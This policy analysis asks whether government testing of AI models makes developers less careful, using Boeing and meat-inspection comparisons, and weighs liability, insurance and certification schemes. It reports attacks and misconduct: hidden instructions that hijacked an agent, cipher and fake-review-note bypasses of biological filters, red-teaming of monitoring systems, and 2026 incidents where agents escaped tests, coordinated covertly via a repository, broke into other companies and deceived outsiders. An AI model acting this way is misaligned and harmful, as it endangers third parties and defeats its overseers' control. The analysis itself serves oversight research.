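The US Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing when it certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed less than five months later, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Investigators linked both crashes to MCAS, a new flight-control system that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down.

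The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's own employees approve design changes on its behalf. After the crashes, the agency asked a panel of American and foreign aviation experts to review how it had certified the MAX. The panel found evidence that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of these employees, HeraldNet reported. It also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the aircraft and that those specialists did not know enough about MCAS. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) adds that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about MCAS.

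These failings made each other worse. The FAA could have kept the riskiest parts of the design for its own engineers, but it had to understand a system to know that the system was risky. According to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA could not have properly assessed Boeing's plans for certifying MCAS. But the panel also wrote that with adequate FAA oversight, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety", as quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*.

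Airlines and passengers had little way of knowing any of this, because the certificate looked the same whether FAA engineers had studied MCAS or left it to Boeing. The certificate was also respected abroad, where both crashes happened. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* said that Boeing had effectively audited its own design, and called the findings a blow to the FAA's long-established position as the world's leading aviation regulator. An airline that trusted the FAA had less reason to ask Boeing how the new system worked. Government approval may therefore have made others less careful, even if it didn't affect Boeing that way.

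The evidence does not suggest that Boeing relied on the FAA to catch its mistakes. JURIST lists production pressures, faulty assumptions and a "culture of concealment" among the causes that a congressional investigation identified. A company that hides information from its regulator is not relying on it to find faults. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which suggests that stricter officials might have helped.

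### When inspection replaces a company's own checks

| | Meat plants before 1997 | California workplaces | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials checked | Every working day | Occasionally and at random | During certification, partly through Boeing's employees |
| What a fault cost the company if officials found it | Extra cleaning and sometimes a delay | Repairs and possibly a fine | Changes to the design and perhaps a later launch |
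| Who had to prevent a repeat | The plant in theory, but often nobody in practice | The employer | Boeing |
| What passing did for the company | It could sell its meat | It still had to cover workers' injuries | It could sell the aircraft, until regulators grounded it |

Daily inspection encourages a company to drop its own checks mainly when the company isn't penalized for the faults the inspector finds. Suppose a machine develops a dangerous fault on one morning in ten, and the company could pay an employee $200 a day to look for it. If a government inspector checks the machine every morning and the company only has to repair what the inspector finds, paying the employee is a waste of money. A fine of more than $2,000 for each fault the inspector finds would make the employee worth paying. If the inspector came at random on one day in a hundred, the fine would have to exceed $200,000.

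Frequent inspection can therefore make a company more careful even when penalties are small. Occasional inspection can do so only if penalties are much heavier or the company already loses money when something goes wrong. California's employers already faced such losses, since they or their insurers paid for injuries whether or not an inspector had visited.

Whoever repairs a fault should also have to work out why the company missed it. GAO auditors returned to eight plants with unacceptable sanitation and found that five still had major problems 3 to 17 weeks later. At one, FSIS staff had reported that the plant had cleaned its dirty overhead structures, but they were dirty again when the auditors returned. The 1996 rule addressed this by requiring plants to prevent faults from recurring, and a plant that kept failing could lose its inspectors and have to close.

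Approval is most likely to make a company less careful if it also protects the company after an accident. FAA approval did not protect Boeing. Regulators had kept the MAX grounded for almost seven months when the review panel reported in October 2019. The prospect of such a loss had not been enough to make Boeing find or disclose the problem in time, so companies won't necessarily be careful just because they lack protection.

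The SAFE AI Act draft proposes placing evaluators inside AI companies, where they would be present every day, like the meat inspectors. A developer that only had to correct what the evaluators found could leave the search for dangerous behaviour to them, particularly if it could later tell a court that they had seen no problem. It would have more reason to keep its own testers if it had to hand over their results first and paid a penalty for serious faults its testers missed. It would also have to explain how they missed each fault, since retraining a model to pass one test may not fix the underlying problem. Evaluators who depended on the developer for pay or information could end up like the Boeing employees who approved designs for the FAA, and customers might not be able to tell them from independent evaluators.

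## How have AI developers behaved since governments began testing their models?

If AI developers relied on government testers to find faults, as some meat plants relied on the morning inspector, they would test less themselves, and the testers would keep finding faults that the companies could easily have found first. Since 2023, developers have fixed faults that government testers found and have let other outsiders examine their work more closely. They have also shortened tests and loosened promises, but most of those changes came before the US government began its largest testing programme in June 2026.

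### From the British institute to classified American tests

In August 2024, nine months after Britain founded its institute, the US Commerce Department's testing centre made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests or include other frontier developers.

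Executive Order 14409 added the classified cyber tests in June 2026. On 4 August officials presented a framework for them to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said officials had not clearly defined either condition. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models. The administration has kept the text secret. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, in The Information, reports that it also declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September.

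Two reported details could affect how much testing developers do themselves. Officials told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. A fault that officials find at that stage can delay the launch, so the developer has a reason to look for it earlier. GAO used the same reasoning when it suggested that inspectors should visit meat plants when it was too late for a quick clean-up. The other detail could reduce developers' testing, because a company's employees would have limited access to the model during the review. If that limit applied to the company's testers, up to 30 days of government testing would directly replace up to 30 days of theirs.

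The two governments then competed for early access. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes another reason, "Because they're American companies". By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

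Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's centre was losing staff. Its director left within days of starting in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. In November ABC News reported that officials at the leaderless centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the White House would soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hoped that the link would bring it more money.

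A developer that works with the centre knows how small it is, so it has little reason to expect the centre to catch every fault. But the tests are still just as useful to the developer as an excuse, because a judge or customer may not know how little the testers could do.

### Faults that government testers found first

The best evidence that government tests improve safety comes from faults that developers had missed. In September 2025 OpenAI described several in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*. American testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections would prevent anyone from exploiting them. But the testers combined the flaws with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent, and their attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem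 within one business day. British testers sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

Anthropic published a similar account the same day. Government testers had attacked the filters that stop its models from helping someone make a biological weapon. The testers got past the filters with methods such as disguising requests with ciphers or adding false notes that a person had already reviewed the conversation. One attack led Anthropic to redesign the filter system instead of fixing only the weakness it exposed.

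Neither company's account suggests that it had stopped looking for flaws. OpenAI's engineers had considered the flaws and misjudged them, which is the kind of mistake an independent check is supposed to catch. But both companies chose which flaws to describe, and neither said how many hours its staff had spent on the same problem before and after the government joined in.

The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) also compared the safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The institute's experts took about 10 minutes to find a method that reliably defeated the first model's safeguards, and more than 7 hours to find one for the second. They eventually defeated the safeguards of every system they tested. The improvement suggests that developers were not leaving biological safety to the government, but government testing may not have caused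 it. Models had become better at biology, and some companies' own policies required stronger safeguards as a result.

Anthropic's biological filters did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Government testers were helping Anthropic improve its filters during part of that time, but they could not have found the gap by attacking a model on which the filters were running.

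Companies' own tests can still stop a launch. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters said in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was reportedly more deceptive than OpenAI would accept and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

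OpenAI gave up a product with this decision, almost four months after the executive order. This is good evidence that the company had not left all testing to the government. It is weaker evidence about cyber tests, because the federal benchmarks measure hacking ability, and OpenAI could not have used them to find out whether its model was deceptive. OpenAI also made the decision after a summer in which its agents had broken into another company, so a second failure would have been unusually embarrassing.

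### Closer access for private evaluators

The leading American developers gave private evaluators more access, although a developer that wanted to do less could have told them that the government was already checking its models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks in March attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that OpenAI allowed a similar exercise that autumn, which also found new weaknesses.

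On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, a place to work, and almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

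This trend continued after the June order, but the order probably did not start it, since METR was already working inside the companies in February. Developers may also have wanted to improve their reputations after the summer's incidents, or to persuade Congress not to impose inspectors on them.

Private evaluation doesn't work well if the developer stops testing. For example, METR (2026) based its assessment of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over 10 business days. If Anthropic had run fewer benchmarks, METR would have known less about the model. In the care model, this kind of outside check complements the company's own work.

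It also gives the company some control over what the public learns. Anthropic could edit METR's summary for Mythos 5.1, although METR approved the final text. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Readers know this evidence exists but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

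Private evaluators may soon have more resources than government evaluators. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, seven times what the Commerce Department's centre receives in a year.

### METR's verdicts on Anthropic

It is hard to track changes in how careful most companies are. Anthropic is a partial exception, because METR has repeatedly reviewed its reports on the risks from its own models. The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and had reached its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) by November 2026. The table lists four of the reviews.

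| Date of review | Anthropic's claim | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible | Agreed |
| May 2026 | The risk from models automating research was very low | The report did not adequately support this |
| October 2026 | The risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low | Probably right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
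| November 2026 | The risk from models automating research was low | Agreed, but the models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

The October 2026 review is the most critical. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right about the level of risk, but they attributed that level more to the models' limited abilities than to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

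If METR is right, Anthropic was safe partly because its models could not yet do much damage. Such a company needs to improve its safeguards before its models become more capable, and government testing might lead it to believe it has more time than it does. The reviews do not show that this happened. METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February report, published before the executive order, failed to support its conclusion.

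The standard of proof also rises as models become more capable. A model that cannot carry out a long plan needs little monitoring, so a short argument may be enough to show it is safe. The same argument would be inadequate for a more capable successor, even if the developer had doubled its safety staff. Between February and August, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low.

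Anthropic also changed its thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to the levels of ability at which its policy treats a model as able to automate AI research or help create novel biological and chemical weapons. The new thresholds may be better, but a researcher who counted how often Anthropic's models crossed a threshold would be measuring a different thing each year.

### Late access, shorter tests and weaker promises

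Some developers have given governments less access than they promised. Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the British institute only after releasing it in March 2025, as TIME reported that August in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A request from the White House may explain that decision.

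Giving government testers late access to a model is poor evidence of moral hazard. A company that relied on them to find faults would want them to test the model before release, when faults are easier to fix. Google's delay in giving access looks more like a result of hurrying to release.

The same explanation fits reports of shorter tests. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch, while some testers of a newer model had less than a week. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. American and British officials had by then been testing OpenAI's models for months, and their help could also have led the company to shorten its tests, but the newspaper's sources did not say so.

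Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework sets conditions for doing so and requires the company to tell the public. It contains no similar provision for a model that has passed a government test.

Anthropic loosened its safety policy in February 2026. Nathan Calvin complained that the company had given up its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that its models were safe enough. He also objected to a separate compliance framework that contains no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Mowshowitz (2026) published the criticism in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* with a reply from Dario Amodei, who defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed safety measures that had cost the company money,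 such as strict biological filters and a delay to its Mythos model.

These changes weakened the companies' commitments to safety, which would be a loss under the care model if the companies also became less careful in practice. But the companies' stated reasons and the timing of the changes both suggest that competition was more of a cause than government testing. The stated reasons are weaker evidence than the timing, because a company that was relying on officials would be unlikely to say so in its policy.

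Developers use government tests to reassure customers. When Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it announced that the American and British institutes had tested the model beforehand. The institutes had not endorsed the model, and Anthropic did not claim that they had. It also described its own tests for catastrophic risk. The following month, the institutes reported that publicly known tricks had got past the model's safeguards in most of the American tests.

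The 2026 framework could make that mistake more common. Nolan reports that some smaller developers expect it to push customers towards "government-approved" closed models. Those customers cannot read the criteria, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that the government has also not published its criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive a model early. If buyers start to prefer reviewed models, a developer may gain more from passing the review than from preventing faults it does not cover.

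### Did government testing play a part in the 2026 incidents?

In 2026, AI agents from several developers acted against real people and organisations during tests. The incidents differed in who set up the test and how the agents got out of the test environment.

| Incident | Who ran or built the test | How the models reached real systems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI | They escaped from the test |
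| Claude models entered other organisations' systems four times | A private partner of Anthropic | A misconfiguration connected them to the internet |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company | The security company Irregular | A misconfiguration connected it to the internet |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol deceived outsiders | The UK AI Security Institute | The institute deliberately gave them internet access |

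The July intrusion into Hugging Face began inside OpenAI. Two of the company's researchers described how at a security conference in August, in an account summarised by Nolan. In early May, agents working on an unreleased model could not complete their assigned security tasks under the normal restrictions. They left notes for one another in an internal software repository, which grew into a kind of message board where they shared partial attacks and divided up the work.

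Government testing is an unlikely cause. The agents started to cooperate about a month before the executive order. Under the federal framework, officials request models that are close to launch, so they would not normally have seen this one, which was not yet ready for release. OpenAI had about two months between the first notes and the breach to notice the cooperation through its own monitoring. In January 2025, METR had warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing models just before release did not adequately manage their risks.

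Anthropic's four intrusions are closer to a case of one organisation relying on another, although the other was a private company rather than a state. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the same partner built all four tests. Claude's instructions falsely said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and Anthropic evidently had not checked for itself that the tests were cut off from the internet. One of the incidents took place in January, but Anthropic did not disclose the first three until 30 July.

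Irregular said the fault in Meta's test was the same type as the one Anthropic had disclosed. When several developers hire outsiders to run similar tests, one kind of mistake can affect them all. A government tester serving the whole industry would carry the same risk.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls the incidents a failure of operational security. It also blames two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic says it had described both in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. So it already knew about the dangerous behaviour but had not made sure that the test environment would contain it.

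Outside scrutiny then led Anthropic to search more thoroughly. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The company discovered the fourth in August while gathering transcripts to give to METR, before METR had examined anything. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, but found nothing else as serious.

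Only the British incident took place in a government's own test. In July the institute gave two models internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 acted outside the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models sent deceptive emails and created fake identities on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

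In this case the government's testers took too little care. They no longer give models internet access by default, and are adding network controls and live monitoring. Because Anthropic had built the model and the institute had chosen the test conditions, a victim seeking compensation might have had trouble working out whom to sue. Anthropic treated the episode as partly its own problem. It studied the nine runs and published its findings on 23 October, alongside the institute's own report.

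Testing a finished model could not have prevented other lapses at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several that the company disclosed in August, including agents that worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources and a training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. A developer has to prevent such lapses itself, whoever tests the model later.

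### Comparisons that could isolate the effect

Even a clear change in developers' behaviour would be hard to attribute to government testing. Competition has grown and models have become much better at hacking, and both changes would produce more incidents even at a company whose safety work had stayed the same. There are also very few companies to compare. If the US government had randomly chosen two of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI to sign testing agreements in 2024, there would have been ten possible pairs. Even if testing had no effect, the chosen two would have had a 1 in 10 chance of turning out to be the least careful of the five.

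AI companies volunteered for government testing, which makes it harder to judge its effect by comparing them with companies that did not. Developers that already cared about safety had more reason to invite testers in, and they may look better for that reason alone. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index*. Between December 2024 and December 2025, Anthropic rose from C to C+ and OpenAI from D+ to C+. Both had testing agreements with the American government. Meta, which had none, rose from F to D. These grades give no sign that testing made Anthropic or OpenAI complacent. But the index gives credit for outside testing and published policies, so a company could improve its grade by signing an agreement while its own testers did less.

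Incident counts can also mislead, as the nuclear contractors' penalties did. A competitor that searched fewer transcripts than Anthropic might report no intrusions and so appear safer.

Comparing two kinds of test within the same company would avoid some of these problems. If government testing leads a developer to do less of its own, its cyber tests should shrink more than its biological tests after August 2026, because the federal benchmarks don't cover biology. Competition should push the developer to cut both. A hypothetical developer might record, for each model, how many weeks of staff time it spends on each kind of test.

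| Type of test | Before August 2026 | After August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 40 weeks | 25 weeks | −15 |
| Biological | 40 weeks | 35 weeks | −5 |

The biological tests suggest that the developer would have cut 5 weeks anyway, which leaves 10 weeks that the federal programme might explain. The programme's effect could be larger, because the summer's hacking incidents gave every developer a new reason to test for cyber risks. But the developer may have cut those 10 weeks only because officials now do the same work. The cut would look more like moral hazard if outsiders also began to find serious cyber faults that both the developer and the government had missed.

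The dispute over British access offers another comparison. The White House asked developers to withhold models from the British institute for reasons unrelated to how dangerous each model was, so the request resembles an experiment. If a developer had been relying on the institute, it would have had to run extra tests on the affected models or release them with fewer checks. Researchers could compare the developer's reported tests for those models with its tests for models released shortly before and after. But the interruption seems to have lasted only a few weeks and affected few models, and American officials may have tested the same models during that time.

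The apparent exclusion of open-weight models could be more useful, because it may last. Some companies release both open and closed models, so researchers could check whether a company's own tests of its closed models become less thorough than its tests of its open ones. Developers already have a good reason to test open models more thoroughly, since they cannot withdraw them after release, and researchers would have to allow for that.

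All three comparisons require figures on staff time and testing periods, which developers rarely publish. Their system cards describe which tests a company ran, and sometimes how long outsiders had to test a model, but a list of tests does not show how much effort went into looking for problems.

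## Which arrangements would keep developers careful?

A government that covers part of a developer's losses can keep the developer careful by charging it for the risk. Trout proposed such a scheme in 2024, in which anyone who trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to buy a government indemnity and pay a fee for each training run.

### Charging for the indemnity

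In the care model, a developer that would have to pay $100 billion for a disaster spends $184 million on care, and a free indemnity for everything above $10 billion cuts this to $69 million. Suppose the government instead charges a fee equal to what it expects to pay out, p(x) × $90 billion. The developer's total cost is then

x + p(x) × $10 billion + p(x) × $90 billion.

The last two terms add up to p(x) × $100 billion, so the developer again spends $184 million on care, and it pays a fee of $45 million. If it spent only $69 million on care, the fee would be $450 million.

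A flat fee, however large, does not restore care, because the developer pays the same amount whether or not it is careful. If the government charged every developer $45 million, assuming they would all be careful, each would spend $69 million on care, and the government would collect a tenth of its expected payout. The early nuclear indemnity had the same flaw.

A risk-based fee can also correct for bankruptcy, because the developer pays it before anything goes wrong. A developer worth $100 billion could not pay for $1 trillion of harm, but it could pay a fee based on the $900 billion it would leave unpaid. It would then spend about $300 million on care, as much as it would if it could pay the full $1 trillion, and the fee would again be about $45 million.

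Trout would use the revenue to match developers' contributions to safety research. Under the proposed formula, the government takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots and squares the total to set the project's funding. A project that received $4 million from one developer would get nothing extra, while one that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million. The formula favours research that helps the whole industry, which each company would otherwise prefer its competitors to fund.

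### Who would estimate the risk?

The fee depends on p(x), which nobody can observe. Trout proposes that a government agency estimate the damage from various disasters and regularly survey experts, perhaps every year, about how likely each one is. The experts would include the developers' staff, who know the most about the models.

To encourage honest answers, Trout would pay the experts according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method from 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If 30 percent of the experts say that a disaster has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, but the group predicted that only 20 percent would say so, those who gave that answer score well. Experts can expect to score best by answering honestly, because people who hold an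 opinion tend to expect more agreement with it than other people do. Each expert should therefore expect their true opinion to be more common than the group predicts. The organisers don't need to know the right answer, which is useful for disasters that may never happen.

Developers would still want to understate their own risks. Trout suggests making the rewards large enough to outweigh this motive, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. The second option would give developers a reason to exaggerate their competitors' risks. The scheme would therefore depend on the independent experts, who Trout says should be the vast majority. Trout would also fine developers for collusion and reward whistleblowers.

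The scoring method rewards experts for honest estimates, but honest estimates can be wrong. Overestimating every developer's risk by the same amount would make fees too high but do little harm, because developers would be just as careful. If the experts put every risk at a tenth of its true size, a developer in the $100 billion example would act as if it had $19 billion at stake and spend $101 million. The worst error would be to give a developer the same estimate however careful it was.

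Trout's proposal comes close to that error. Its sample survey question has experts estimate how likely a disaster is from an AI trained with a given amount of computing power, and the proposal recommends basing the fee on that amount. This would discourage very large training runs, but a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for runs of the same size. To set fees that reward care, the experts would have to compare the developers' safeguards, which they could do only with access to each company's test results and security arrangements.

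Insurers' experience, which Trout reviewed in 2025, suggests that people can price rare disasters, at least on average. American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack. Life insurers coped fairly well with the coronavirus pandemic, but business interruption insurers took heavy losses because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Trout concludes that insurers price the dangers they foresee fairly well and other dangers very badly. But an insurer can make a profit while charging careful and careless customers the same, and Trout acknowledges that the cyber figures are weak evidence of how accurately insurers price individual customers' risks.

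Two proposals would give insurers more information about AI risk. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and recommends the same for the most severe AI risks. This would mainly help with dangers nobody had thought to price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that governments share summary scores from their classified tests of AI models. Those scores would differ between models, so they could help set individual fees. However, they would show how dangerous a model's abilities were, not how well its developer controlled them.

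### An insurer owned by the developers

Trout's 2025 proposal would require a few frontier developers to each carry at least about $2 billion of private insurance against specific catastrophes that insurers usually exclude, including biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. Developers could not buy this insurance from their own subsidiaries, because a company that insures itself has no outside inspector.

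Ordinary insurers would probably not sell that much. After talking to some of them, Trout expected a few to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for 6 to 10 percent of that amount a year, and little to be available much above $500 million. Investors could add a similar amount through catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose their value if a specified disaster occurs. Reti and Weil (2026) estimate in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* that five leading developers could initially raise $350 million to $500 million between them this way.

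Trout would therefore encourage the developers to set up a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they refused, the government would force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price. Like reactor owners, members of a mutual would have a reason to watch one another. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist say that the mutual would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. It could also make each member pay the first part of any loss, and refuse claims from grossly negligent members.

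The insurance itself would create little moral hazard for the largest disasters. If five members shared a $2 billion payout equally, the developer at fault would still bear $400 million of it, plus everything above $2 billion. The insurance would reduce that developer's loss from a $100 billion disaster by less than 2 percent.

But the mutual would also have little money at stake in such a disaster. Reducing its probability from 0.5 percent to 0.05 percent would, on average, save society $450 million and the mutual $9 million. The mutual's inspectors would have a good financial reason to prevent $2 billion accidents, but no extra reason to stop them from growing into $100 billion ones. Trout notes that an insurer whose survival is in danger may try harder than these averages suggest. Many precautions against $2 billion accidents would also help against $100 billion ones.

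The most serious objection is that insurers cannot tell how risky each AI developer is. Trout replies that insurers can require a precaution even if they cannot price it, as cyber insurers do when they insist that customers use more than a password to log in. This works for precautions that experts already understand. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist concede that insurers cannot effectively encourage good behaviour unless they can model a technology's risks accurately. All three work for or advise a company that is developing risk models, so they have an interest in saying that insurers need them. But the concession also weakens their case for relying on insurance now.

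If courts judged negligence by industry practice, a mutual that insured every frontier developer could reduce its payouts by keeping safety standards low across the industry. Trout therefore prefers strict liability. Some form of liability is essential in any case, because a developer that owes victims nothing has no liability to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned California's advisers that insurance alone would not make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

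Other designs combine private and public money. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for smaller recurring losses, and federal cover for the largest. The pool seems to cover the wrong losses, because recurring losses are the ones that show which developers are careless. Insurers could charge each developer separately for them, and sharing them across the industry would waste that information.

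### Making competitors pay what a bankrupt developer cannot

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a developer caused more harm than it could pay for, the other frontier developers would cover the rest, with riskier ones paying more. This would not require setting up an insurer. Victims would receive more money, and developers would have a reason to watch each other and share safety tools.

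Friedman argues that making competitors pay for a developer's disaster would not make the developer less careful, because they would pay only after it had exhausted its own assets. Its whole value would in effect be a deductible. The care model supports this argument. A developer worth $100 billion that could cause a $500 billion disaster would lose everything with or without the scheme, so it would spend $184 million on care either way.

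For the same reason, any improvement in care would have to come from its competitors. Suppose there were five such developers. If the other four could make this one take as much care as was best for all five together, it would spend $265 million, and the probability of a disaster would fall from 0.05 percent to 0.01 percent. The four would need to know what happened inside its laboratories and have some way to punish it. The antitrust exemption Friedman suggests would make safety agreements legal, but the developer would still have to show its secrets to competitors.

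Friedman is not sure that a developer should always go bankrupt before its competitors pay. A company close to an important safety discovery might be worth saving, and if it failed, a less careful competitor or a foreign company might hire its staff and buy its technology. But if competitors started to pay once the loss passed $10 billion, the developer would spend only $69 million on care, just as it would with a free government indemnity. Friedman's best remedy is to treat the competitors' payments as loans, because a developer that eventually repaid them in full would have as much to lose as before.

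A formula would set each competitor's share. Friedman suggests basing it on measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue, much as the US deposit insurer uses a formula to charge banks. All three measure the size of the business, so a developer that doubled its safety staff would owe the same share unless the formula also included test or audit results.

The scheme might also make a government rescue more likely. In the example, the four surviving developers would owe $100 billion each, which is everything they have. One company's disaster would bankrupt the whole American industry, and a government that considered AI vital to national security would be unlikely to let that happen. Developers that expected a rescue would have less reason to watch each other. Capping each competitor's payment would make the threat of having to pay more believable, but it would leave more of the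 harm uncompensated.

### Certification in exchange for protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits if they meet a safety standard. A government commission would license private organisations to write standards and audit developers every year. A developer that chose to join and passed would be protected from claims over harm its customers caused by misusing its models. It would remain liable for its own accidents, such as a model escaping during testing, and would lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

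Ball argues that the law treats other basic technologies this way. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and a developer of general-purpose AI likewise could not pay for all the harm people do with it. The comparison is weaker for a developer that can tell what a customer is asking for and refuse, which a telephone company normally cannot do.

A certified developer has little financial reason to exceed the standard, at least for misuse. Whether certification makes it more or less careful depends on how much it feared lawsuits before. Suppose the standard requires $100 million of care and misuse is the only danger. A developer that would have spent more than that for fear of lawsuits can now cut back to $100 million, while one that would have spent less has to spend more to be certified.

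| Expected damages for a disaster | Spending without certification | Spending with certification | Probability without certification | Probability with certification | Costliest standard the developer would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $69 million | $100 million | 0.50% | 0.27% | $119 million |
| $100 billion | $184 million | $100 million | 0.05% | 0.27% | $234 million |

Certification makes the developer in the first row safer and the one in the second row more dangerous. The last column adds the developer's spending on care without certification to the $50 million it would expect to pay in damages, since it would not join a scheme that cost more than the total. A commission could therefore demand $230 million of care from a developer that expected to pay $100 billion, which is more than liability alone would produce. It could demand much less from a developer that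 faced little liability. Ball's scheme thus works best when it replaces strong liability with a strict standard.

Competition between certifiers could make the standard too lenient. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares certifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which depended on fees from the companies whose securities they rated. Weil adds that a liability shield replaces developers' general motive to reduce risk with a motive to do whatever earns the shield.

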